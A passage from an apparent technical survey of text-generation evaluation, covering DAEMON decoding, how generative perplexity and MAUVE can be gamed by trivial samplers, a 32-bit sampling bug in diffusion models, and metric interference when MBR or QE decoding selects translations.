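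| Tokens repeated within 16 (%) | 12.8 | 12.4 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
| Tokens repeated within 32 (%) | 21.3 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Coherence | 62.3 | 57.3 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Diversity | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 92.6 |
| Perplexity of the generated text | 23.2 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| MAUVE (held out, higher is better) | – | 78.3 | 88.1 | 80.1 | 90.7 |

With OPT-6.7B, DAEMON came closer to the human average than top-p sampling on all nine targets. With GPT-2 XL it did so on only five, and top-p was closer on the other four even though it had not been fitted to any of them. DAEMON's advantage with GPT-2 XL came mostly from coherence and perplexity, where top-p missed the human average by 5 to 6 points. DAEMON's match is inexact partly because its sampler chooses from only 25 candidates and compares them one prompt at a time, while the constraints apply to averages over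 all texts.

MAUVE is the held-out metric because it can't be computed for a single candidate, so it can't be part of the formula for q. On Wikipedia, it was about 10 points higher than with top-p for both models. On news, the gain was only about 2 points (97.4 against 95.3 with GPT-2 XL).

A 10-point gain in MAUVE is hard to interpret, because greedy decoding scored 59.7 in the same test even though 61% of its four-token sequences were repeats. Pillutla and colleagues had measured a score for greedy decoding equivalent to 1.6 on the same 100-point scale. They used 5,000 texts of up to 1,024 tokens, while Ji and colleagues used 802 prompts and much shorter texts. MAUVE scores from the two setups are evidently not comparable.

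#### Perplexity on human text

The reported perplexity on human text fell from 23.1 to 22.0 for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia and from 13.9 to 13.1 on news. For OPT-6.7B, it fell from 16.4 to 16.2 on Wikipedia and from 10.8 to 10.2 on news. These decreases agree with the theorem, but they are for the ideal distribution q, which the sampler that generated the texts cannot fully match.

DAEMON chooses each text from 25 candidates, so it can make a text at most 25 times as likely as before. The log-loss can therefore fall by at most log 25, or 3.2 nats per text. Ignoring the change in temperature, that could lower the perplexity of a 200-token text from 23.1 to about 22.7. Lowering it to 22.0 would require a reduction of almost 10 nats.

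The calculation may also contain a mistake. The formula in the paper's appendix includes log Z once for the whole test set, when it should appear once per text. It also estimates Z by summing over only the test texts. If the code followed this formula, 22.0 is not a true perplexity. The theorem doesn't depend on this calculation.

#### The human comparison

Ji and colleagues also paid three annotators to compare GPT-2 XL's continuations of 100 Wikipedia prompts. The annotators preferred DAEMON's text to top-p sampling's for coherence 66% of the time, preferred top-p's 15% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. For fluency the split was 54% to 33%, and for informativeness 45% to 30%. DAEMON also beat three other methods on every criterion, although two of the nine differences were not statistically significant.

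The human ratings are the best evidence that the gains carried over, but they are not fully independent of the targets. The guidelines defined fluency partly as an absence of repetition. The researchers also checked the ratings by hand, rejected those they considered obvious misjudgments, such as a higher fluency rating for the text with more repetition or grammar mistakes, and asked for new ones. Both steps steer the ratings towards text with less repetition, which most of the nine targets already measure. The coherence ratings, where DAEMON won by the largest margin, are less affected because annotators had to consider logic and chronology as well as topic.

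### How independent MAUVE is

In the Wikipedia results, GPT-2 XL generates half of the texts, computes one of the nine targets, and produces the vectors that MAUVE, the held-out metric, sorts into clusters. Both that target and MAUVE could therefore miss a flaw that GPT-2 XL does not detect.

There is good evidence of one such flaw. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, replaced ten consecutive tokens in human-written passages with random ones and recomputed MAUVE. With vectors from GPT-2 Large, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL, the score fell by 1.3% when the random tokens were at the start, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. With vectors from RoBERTa, it fell by at least 89% in every position. MAUVE uses the vector of the final token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text. GPT-2 XL probably has the same weakness,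 in which case the MAUVE scores for DAEMON mostly reflect how the texts end.

He et al. also found that the small and medium GPT-2 models each assign lower perplexity to text they generated themselves than to text from a larger GPT-2 model. This sort of bias can't explain the MAUVE gain, which was just as large when OPT-6.7B generated the texts.

MAUVE also differs from the perplexity target. Contrastive search, which avoids tokens too similar to the preceding ones, produced text with a perplexity of 5.25, far from the human 23.2. It still had the highest MAUVE score of any method except DAEMON (83.3). *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) reports that MAUVE's clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. MAUVE is therefore fairly different from the seven repetition targets but closer to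 the coherence target. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports that the metric remains informative when its vectors come from a model that has been used for generation.

So MAUVE is partly independent here. Recomputing it with RoBERTa vectors would have been a cheap and much stronger check.

A smaller experiment on summarising news articles used ROUGE, a held-out metric with no connection to GPT-2. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. DAEMON scored 41.9 on the single-word version, against 40.9 for contrastive search and 34.4 for top-p. Top-p may have scored so much lower mostly because sampling suits summarisation badly. Ji and colleagues didn't compare DAEMON with beam search, a more natural rival for this task.

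### What happens to metrics outside the set

Ji and colleagues removed the targets one group at a time, with GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, and measured the metric they had removed.

| Removed from the set | Metric measured | Human | Full set | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences (all three) | Repeated 4-token sequences (%) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 3.57 |
| Coherence | Coherence | 62.3 | 62.5 | 57.6 |
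| Perplexity | Perplexity of the generated text | 23.2 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| Repeated tokens (all three) | Tokens repeated within 32 (%) | 21.3 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Diversity | Diversity | 92.5 | 92.2 | 93.0 |

Three of the five drifted well away from the human average. Coherence returned almost to its level under top-p sampling (57.3), so matching the other eight metrics barely improved it. Repetition, at 3.57, was worse than under top-p (1.19) or top-k sampling (2.11). The remaining targets may have caused some of this repetition. Ji and colleagues suspect that SimCSE gives higher coherence scores to text that reuses earlier words, in which case raising coherence would also encourage repetition. They don't report the repetition rate of plain sampling at temperature 0.97, so it is unclear how much of the repetition came from the targets.

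Diversity and token repetition stayed about as close to the human average as before, presumably because other metrics in the set measure much the same thing. But diversity fell to 86.8 when the repeated-sequence metrics were removed, even though it was still a target. This is another sign that the 25-candidate sampler is only approximate.

An appendix to the paper reports that optimising a single metric leaves all the others nearly unchanged, which seems to contradict these results. With only four-token repetition optimised, for example, coherence is 62.5. But every figure in that row is identical to the main result with nine targets, and the rows for coherence and token repetition are identical to each other. Probably all nine coefficients stayed in place, and the single metric was used only to choose the temperature and the number of candidates, which the appendix describes searching over.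 If so, the test shows that DAEMON is not very sensitive to those two settings, but it provides no evidence about metrics outside the set.

The theorem doesn't prevent such metrics from getting worse either. In the example with dates, suppose that half of the model's texts with a date contain a false statement, compared with a tenth of those without. The untuned model then makes false statements in 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% of its texts. Matching the human rate of dates makes texts with dates more common but doesn't change how often either kind contains a false statement, so the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The log-loss on human text still falls by 0.22 nats, as the theorem guarantees.

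A better log-loss limits how far other metrics can be from their human averages, but only weakly. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap for any metric scored from 0 to 1 is at most √(KL(human‖q)/2). Matching lowers the KL divergence, but the limit is informative only if the remaining divergence is below 2 nats for a whole text, which is hard for a model to achieve over 200 tokens.

None of the nine targets measures factual accuracy or consistency, so they can miss errors of both kinds. In one of the paper's randomly selected samples, DAEMON continues an article on Chad by giving the country "a temperate rainless climate and abundant rainfall". It also puts the population at around 8 million and the number of people in work at more than 50 million. The other methods did no better with this prompt. Typical sampling, which favours tokens of about average surprise, placed Chad under the Holy Roman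 Empire.

### Later tests of matching

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-run of DAEMON or applied it to a recent model. In related work, *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats the choice of each token as an optimisation problem, with several classical decoders as special cases. Other researchers do the matching during training instead of decoding.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing matching with maximising in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*. They used two methods to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to write code. One brought the average internal features of the model's outputs, as measured by a frozen copy of the model, closer to those of the dataset's reference solutions. The other used reinforcement learning to maximise the share of programs that passed their tests. Accuracy rose from 48% to 55% with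 matching and to 54% with maximising. Log-loss on held-out solutions, initially 0.338 per token, fell to 0.207 with matching but rose to 0.774 with maximising.

We would expect this from the date example, but the two methods differ in other ways. There are far more than nine matched features, and a pass-or-fail reward carries much less information. The best matching runs could also include ordinary next-token training, which lowers log-loss directly. Matching still reached about 0.25 without it.

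Jelassi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on translation, with BLEU as the reward and COMET held out. When both methods started from a model that already had some ordinary training, maximising did slightly better on BLEU (0.195 against 0.185) and matching slightly better on COMET (0.734 against 0.724).

Matching some statistics can still worsen qualities that were not matched. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, trained models of up to nine billion parameters to solve approximately the same problem as DAEMON. In one experiment, they got an image model to generate six wild animals in more equal proportions, but the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, worsened from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the images showed animals outside the intended class, and some blended several animals.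 When they matched a protein model to the structures found in nature, the variety of its proteins became nearly five times closer to natural variety, but more of the designs failed.

Smith and colleagues also trained a language model to use male and female characters equally often in children's stories about given professions. Before training, 18% of its stories about lawyers featured a woman, while 41% of American lawyers are women. The target was parity rather than the real share or the share in human stories, so the log-loss guarantee does not apply. The stories became more balanced for four of the six professions left out of the training and less balanced for the other two.

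## Low perplexity from incoherent text

DAEMON tuned generated text towards the perplexity of human writing. Researchers who build diffusion language models usually treat lower perplexity as better. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) got a perplexity close to that of real web pages from a program that prints the same list of common words every time.

### How researchers score diffusion models

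A diffusion language model works on the whole text at once instead of writing from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, a neural network predicts all the blanks, and the sampler fills in some of them. Other kinds, which Dieleman (2026) surveys in *Continuous diffusion language models*, represent tokens as vectors and gradually remove random noise from them. In principle, all of these models can produce 1,024 tokens in far fewer than 1,024 steps.

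Masked models are faster but harder to evaluate. A left-to-right model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive token. A masked model can produce the same text by filling the blanks in an enormous number of orders, and the text's probability is a sum over all of them, which has too many terms to compute. Researchers can calculate an upper limit on a masked model's perplexity on human text, but the gap between this limit and the true perplexity varies by model, so a model with a lower limit isn't necessarily better.

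Most papers therefore report generative perplexity. The researchers generate texts of L tokens, feed them to a second, left-to-right model (usually GPT-2 Large), and compute how predictable that model finds them:

generative perplexity = exp( (1/L) · average of −log R(x) over generated texts x )

Here R(x) is the probability that the second model, the scorer, gives to the text.

### Why repeating one text is optimal

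Let G(x) be the probability that the generator produces x. For any text,

−log R(x) = −log G(x) + log( G(x)/R(x) )

Averaged over generated texts, the first term on the right is the generator's entropy H(G), which measures how varied its outputs are. The second is KL(G‖R), its divergence from the scorer. So

average of −log R(x) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

Generative perplexity falls if the generator moves closer to the scorer, but also if the generator becomes less varied. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that if the divergence between generator and scorer is held constant, losing δ nats of entropy per token multiplies generative perplexity by exp(−δ). A loss of 0.3 nats per token lowers it by 26%.

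The average also can't go below the smallest value of −log R(x), and a generator reaches that minimum by always producing the scorer's single most probable text. Suppose the scorer's probabilities are those from the soup example and each text is one token long:

| Generator | Entropy | Divergence from scorer | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the scorer | 1.19 | 0 | 3.30 |
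| Top-p with p = 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.73 |
| Always "hot" | 0 | 0.62 | 1.85 |

The perfect copy gets the worst score of the three.

Perplexity on held-out human text doesn't have this problem. Its logarithm has a similar form, (H(P) + KL(P‖G)) divided by the length, where P is the distribution of human text. H(P) is the same for every model, so only the divergence can change the ranking. The divergence is also measured in the other direction, so it becomes infinite if the model can never produce some text that people write. Under generative perplexity, by contrast, a generator that drops texts making up half of the scorer's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only log 2, which adds less than 0.1% to the score over 1,024 tokens. The loss of entropy cancels this increase if the dropped texts are, on average, as predictable to the scorer as the rest. If they are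 less predictable, the score improves.

Subtracting H(G) would fix this, but a normal test generates too few texts to estimate it. If a model generates 1,024 texts and all of them differ, the simplest estimate is log 1,024, whether the model could have produced 2,000 different texts or billions.

### Four samplers without a model

Franca and Tong built four samplers that use only counts of common tokens and phrases, without a neural network or any input from the scorer.

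- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-k does the same for the first half of the text, then copies it as the second half.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when the list runs out. Every output is identical.
- Phrase bank-m strings together random five-token phrases from the m most common ones.

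They compared these with trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using 1,024 texts of up to 1,024 tokens from each source. They computed generative perplexity and also token entropy, which many papers report as a safeguard against repetition. Token entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over different words, averaged over all texts. A text that repeats one token has a token entropy of zero, and one that uses 400 different tokens equally often has log 400, or 5.99.

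| Source | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid (trained, 1.3 billion parameters) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| MDLM (trained, masked) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 beats Plaid on both of the usual metrics, although its text begins ", the. to of and a in that". Shorter lists lower perplexity further. Periodic samplers whose token entropy falls within the range of the trained models (5.18 to 5.64) have generative perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of real text. This is probably because GPT-2 can predict the list almost perfectly once it starts to repeat. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) reports a test that supports this explanation.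 Making each text repeat a real passage halfway through reduced generative perplexity from 14.9 to 4.6.

The other samplers are weaker evidence. Phrase bank and Top-64 IID have lower token entropy than any trained model in the comparison, so a researcher who checked it would probably have become suspicious.

On LM1B, a collection of news text, Periodic-64 had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model. Pynadath and colleagues note that LM1B's sentences are in shuffled order, so even the human text makes no sense from one sentence to the next. This presumably raises its perplexity and makes it unusually easy to beat.

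### Why token entropy did not close the gap

Token entropy is computed within each text, so it can't detect that all the texts are the same. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this by using 1,024 copies of one real passage, chosen for its varied vocabulary and low perplexity, as the output. Generative perplexity improved from 14.91 to 6.43 and token entropy rose from 5.436 to 5.735, but MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, fell from 0.962 to 0.004.

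Replacing token entropy with another score for individual texts would not help. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) proved in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* that, for any two such scores, a generator with at most two different outputs can reach every optimal trade-off. If each possible text is a point on a graph, with one score on each axis, a generator's average scores are a weighted average of these points and so lie within the shape they enclose. The best trade-offs lie on the edge of that shape, where every position is either a single text or a mixture of two.

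Pynadath and colleagues propose a different remedy. They found that temperature changes of around 0.1 could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models, so they recommend testing each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal token entropy. This prevents a developer from ranking higher just by choosing a favorable temperature. But the method assumes that a generator with higher token entropy also has higher H(G), whereas Periodic-400 has the highest token entropy in the table and an H(G) of zero. The assumption may be reasonable for one model at several temperatures, but it is much less reliable for comparing models that fail in different ways.

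Franca and Tong also tried position-wise entropy, which measures how much the first token varies across texts, then the second, and so on. It is zero for Periodic-400, which prints the same text every time. Dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of this entropy removes the advantage of repeating one text, but Mirror-5000 then scores better than every trained diffusion model. Its tokens vary as much at each position as independent draws would, while the scorer can still predict the copied half of each text.

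Generative perplexity is still used. *RangeSWA* (October 2026) reports it together with token entropy, flags results for one model when entropy is below 5, and counts repeated four-word sequences within each text. The repetition count would catch Periodic-400. A generator that always returned the same well-written passage would probably pass all three checks.

### How the rankings changed

Franca and Tong then re-scored 12 trained models on OpenWebText, 11 of them diffusion models. They used six metrics that compare collections of text, including MAUVE and a new one based on compression. They also asked four language models to choose the better of two texts, and nine people to choose between 35-word openings. The table gives each model's rank, and its language model ranking comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, the strongest of the four judges.

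| Model | Generative perplexity | Rank by perplexity | Rank by the six metrics | Rank by Nemotron | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Left-to-right baseline | 35.3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| FMLM | 45.1 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| SDTT teacher | 54.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
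| FLM | 62.8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

CoBit-M drops from first to last. Its texts are far more alike than real ones, with an average BLEU score of 0.545 between two outputs, compared with 0.050 for web text. Giving CoBit-M more sampling steps lowered its perplexity below that of human text and moved its output further from human text on another of the six metrics. The same happened with ELF-B, a relative of ELF-M, but in that case the cause was repetition within each text.

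Generative perplexity still has some use for ordinary models. Calculated from the ranks in the table, its correlation with the human ratings is 0.66, almost the same as Nemotron's 0.67. The correlation for the six metrics combined is only 0.20. Franca and Tong prefer language model judges to generative perplexity for measuring quality, but the human ratings of these 12 models give little reason to choose between them. Nemotron's advantage is that it also ranks the four untrained samplers last.

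The human ratings also have limits. They rest on 300 comparisons, and a person who reads two short openings can't notice that a model keeps writing the same thing. The raters even placed ELF-M and Plaid above real text. Language model judges that see two texts at a time can't detect this repetition either, which may explain why Nemotron put CoBit-M third. MiniMax-M3 was a poor judge, declaring a tie in 93% of comparisons and ranking Top-64 IID third out of 21 sources.

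The six metrics also disagree with each other, and four different models come first on at least one of them. Some of the reasons are technical:

- MAUVE depends on the number of texts. Duo is fourth with 128 texts per model and eighth with 1,024.
- Rankings change with the network that converts texts into vectors. Switching networks moves ELF-M from second place to ninth, whereas changing the formula for the distance hardly matters.
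- The compression metric looks back at most 2.5 bytes, or two to three letters, so it can't detect incoherence between sentences.
- A metric based on short character sequences ranks Mirror-5000 above two trained models on OpenWebText, and above most of them on LM1B.

Generative perplexity can detect faults that MAUVE misses. Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of 128-token passages with tokens from unrelated texts. Generative perplexity rose from 26 to 44, while MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.958. The small change in MAUVE is consistent with He and colleagues' earlier finding that it is insensitive to errors in the middle of a text.

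### Rounding errors that improved the score

A sampler can become fitted to a metric even if nobody designed it that way. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces a series of good results to the precision of the random numbers in widely shared code.

To draw a token, the code adds random noise to each option's log-probability and picks the option with the highest total. The noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest possible u is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the noise can't exceed 16.6, compared with 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. An improbable option is picked only when its noise is very large, so the 32-bit cap makes such options come up too rarely.

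This matters because a masked model draws for every blank at every step, and the most likely result is that the blank stays blank. It would have little effect if the sampler drew each token once. At the start of a 1,000-step run, each blank has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being filled, so a token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 in 10 million chance of being drawn at that step. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, 32-bit sampling picks that token about 55% as often as it should, and a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 0.3% as often as it should. The effect resembles a lower temperature, and it gets stronger with more steps because each token's chance per step gets smaller.

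Zheng and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing only the random numbers. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit sampling raised generative perplexity from 31.24 to 126.11 and token entropy from 5.17 to 5.66. When they kept 64 bits but imposed the 32-bit cap, the values fell to 28.64 and 5.12. Each figure comes from only eight texts, but the differences are very large. Masked models had seemed to overtake comparable left-to-right models at around 2,000 steps. With 64-bit sampling, their generative perplexity was about 100, while the left-to-right model's was below 40.

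Some later papers, such as *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) and *Beyond Masks* (2026), sample in 64 bits for this reason, but the problem may persist. Jiang and colleagues report a generative perplexity of 42.25 for MDLM at 1,024 steps, while Franca and Tong report 110.5. Amin and colleagues tested the public version of MDLM at both precisions and got 42.5 with 32 bits and 107.1 with 64, so Jiang and colleagues probably used 32 bits and Franca and Tong 64.

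Amin and colleagues also found that sharper sampling can improve the text itself. They combined 32-bit sampling with a temperature of 0.9, which cut MDLM's generative perplexity at 1,024 steps from 107.1 to 21.8 and its token entropy from 5.63 to 5.01. A language model rated the outputs and sorted them by content, in groups of eight. Quality rose from 5.15 to 5.47 out of 10 and diversity from 8.07 to 8.75. Subject matter became more varied even though vocabulary became less so, partly because fewer texts were unusable. Four other judges agreed about quality, but there was no human panel.

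Their explanation is that a masked model fills several blanks independently in the same step, so it can write "New" next to "Angeles". Favouring likely tokens makes such mismatches rarer. Sharpening can therefore correct a fault in the sampler, but generative perplexity doesn't show when it has. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave samplers exact probabilities from a simple artificial language to check the output against the truth. Sharpening alone improved generative perplexity even when the output did not follow the true probabilities.

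Amin and colleagues found a similar mismatch between MDLM and DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to generate text in fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower in all eight comparisons. The judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven comparisons and equal in the other, and rated MDLM more diverse in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible text, and repeated text is easy for a scoring model to predict.

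## Choosing translations with the metrics that grade them

Generative perplexity improves whenever text becomes more predictable, even if the text makes no sense. Translation metrics have a firmer basis because they check an output against its source or a human translation. But *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent editions of WMT, the field's main annual competition, used a metric to choose among candidate translations or to build training data. If the same metric or a closely related one then grades the result, a high score is weaker evidence of quality.

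### How MBR and QE decoding pick a translation

Suppose a model samples three candidate translations of the German sentence "Die Sitzung beginnt um 15 Uhr" ("The meeting begins at 3 pm"), and one of them gives the wrong time. The scores are illustrative.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | MBR score | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The meeting starts at 3 pm | – | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
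| B: The meeting begins at 3 pm | 0.94 | – | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| C: The meeting begins at 5 pm | 0.88 | 0.96 | – | 0.92 | 0.86 |

MBR decoding uses a metric that compares a translation with a reference. A new sentence has no human reference, so the other candidates stand in for one:

MBR score of h = average of u(h, y) over the other candidates y

Here u(h, y) is the metric's score for h with y as the reference. B has the highest average, (0.94 + 0.96)/2 = 0.95, so MBR decoding returns B. The method assumes that the model's candidates resemble the translations people would write. If so, the candidate closest to the rest is probably close to a human translation.

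QE decoding is best-of-n with a quality estimation metric, which scores each candidate against the source sentence alone. C has the highest QE score, so the system returns a translation with the wrong time.

MBR decoding avoids this mistake only because the other two candidates have the right time. If A were "The meeting starts at 5 pm", its similarity would be 0.94 to C and 0.88 to B, and MBR decoding would also choose C. The similarity metric in this example is not very sensitive to numbers, because changing "3" to "5" lowers the score less than changing "begins" to "starts".

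QE decoding needs one score per candidate and MBR decoding needs one per pair of candidates, so 128 candidates require 128 scores for QE and about 16,000 for MBR.

### Early results with professional raters

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) were the first to use neural metrics for MBR decoding, in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They sampled 1,000 candidates per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters. Professional translators marked the errors in the chosen translations, counting 1 point for most minor errors and 5 for each major error.

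In English-to-German translation, beam search averaged 2.03 error points per sentence. MBR decoding with two versions of BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, averaged 1.57 and 1.66, a significant improvement. BLEU fell from 34.3 with beam search to 29.2 and 25.4 with MBR, so a developer using BLEU as the held-out metric would have rejected the better translations.

The same study also found several cases where the method didn't work:

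- With chrF or YiSi, a metric based on word embeddings, MBR decoding from English to German had more errors than beam search (2.14 and 2.45 points).
- From German to English, beam search already averaged only 0.35 points, and the improvement with BLEURT was not significant.
- With a smaller model of 93 million parameters, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the translators' average rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6.
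- QE decoding with two versions of COMET got ratings of 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search.

Some of the translations chosen by QE decoding were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding is safer because an unrelated candidate will not resemble the others, whereas QE decoding has no such check. Their candidates came from unrestricted sampling, which produces more bad translations than the sampling methods used in later studies.

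### Using MBR decoding to find COMET's blind spots

A search for high-scoring translations can also show which errors a metric fails to penalise. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran MBR decoding with COMET on 100 samples per sentence and read the results. For a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, the chosen translation gave the year as 1980. They found several such cases, even though most of the samples had the right number.

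They then counted wrong numbers across 2,002 sentences, checking by hand that the mismatches were real errors. Beam search made the fewest mistakes with numbers. Choosing translations with BLEU got about 4.4% of numbers wrong, compared with 4.6% for chrF++, a variant of chrF, 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. Choosing with COMET also led to more misspelled names.

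To measure how little COMET responds to errors in numbers and names, Amrhein and Sennrich altered one detail of a human translation at a time and recorded how far its MBR score fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average and changing a person's name by 0.068, while the same kinds of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. The order was the same when they altered beam search output and compared it with human references, so the fault was in COMET itself and not only in the use of candidates as references.

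Retraining COMET with about 61,000 added artificial examples, which had wrong numbers or names and reduced scores, helped only partly. Translations chosen with the retrained COMET had fewer wrong numbers, but the metric still penalised a swapped digit much less than a misspelled noun. Its agreement with human rankings of translation systems hardly changed (the correlation moved by no more than 0.006 on average). That agreement is the usual test of a metric, so the test would probably not have revealed the fault in the first place.

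### Single metrics and ensembles with Gemini

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether grading MBR output with a different metric avoids the problem, as developers had generally assumed. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, chose among them with each of more than a dozen metrics, and then graded every result with every metric. The table shows some of the averages over 14 language pairs. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are neural metrics trained on human ratings, and MetricX-QE is the version of MetricX that needs no reference translation.

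| Decoding | MetricX error (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| QE with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

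On each metric, the translations selected with that metric score best. Whether MBR decoding with MetricX appears to work on held-out metrics depends on which one is used. XCOMET-XXL improves by 3.2 points, but chrF falls by 6.9, and COMET-22 and BLEURT fall slightly.

Kovacs and colleagues had human raters mark errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs: English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese to English. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In four cases, the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, including those chosen with MetricX for Chinese to English and with MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam. Other neural metrics had given the same translations significantly better scores than the greedy ones.

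#### A fluent mistranslation

In one Chinese example, a customer asks whether an online order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL both chose a smoother sentence in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The source doesn't mention stock, and the rater gave this version 10 points for accuracy errors.

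MetricX scored the mistranslation at 0.26, compared with 0.66 for the greedy version (lower is better). XCOMET-XXL scored it at the maximum of 1.000, up from 0.999, so using XCOMET-XXL as a held-out metric would not have revealed the error. COMET-22 and the quality estimation metric CometKiwi23-XXL both rated the mistranslation worse than the greedy version.

Many of the human ratings follow this pattern. For Chinese user reviews, MBR decoding with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX contributes to this because it compares candidates only with each other, not with the source sentence. A fluent mistake that appears in many candidates can then be chosen, as in the meeting-time example. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE uses the source and had similar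 problems.

#### Averaging the ranks

Kovacs and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine several metrics. In the most successful one, each metric ranked the 128 candidates and the system returned the candidate with the best average rank. It used the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, BLEU and chrF. The raters found its translations significantly better overall than those from greedy decoding, and it was the best system for every language pair except English to Hindi.

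One would expect this if the metrics make different mistakes, since averaging removes only the errors they don't share. It may also explain why weak metrics did no obvious harm. On its own, chrF had almost no correlation with the human scores for Chinese to English (0.04, compared with 0.25 for MetricX), yet the winning ensemble included it. In the online order example, the ensemble avoided the mistranslation, but the translation it chose was clumsier than the greedy one and got 2 error points instead of 1.

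Across seven types of text in the German and Chinese data, the ensemble had fewer errors than greedy decoding on five but more on news in both language pairs, though the groups are small and none of the differences was significant. Selecting with an ensemble of ten or so metrics also leaves a developer few independent metrics to use as held-out checks, which increases the need for human raters.

### Metric interference

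Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, named the wider problem metric interference (MINT). It occurs when developers evaluate a system with the same metric that helped shape its output, or a related one. The interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect if it influences the model's weights, for example by selecting the training data.

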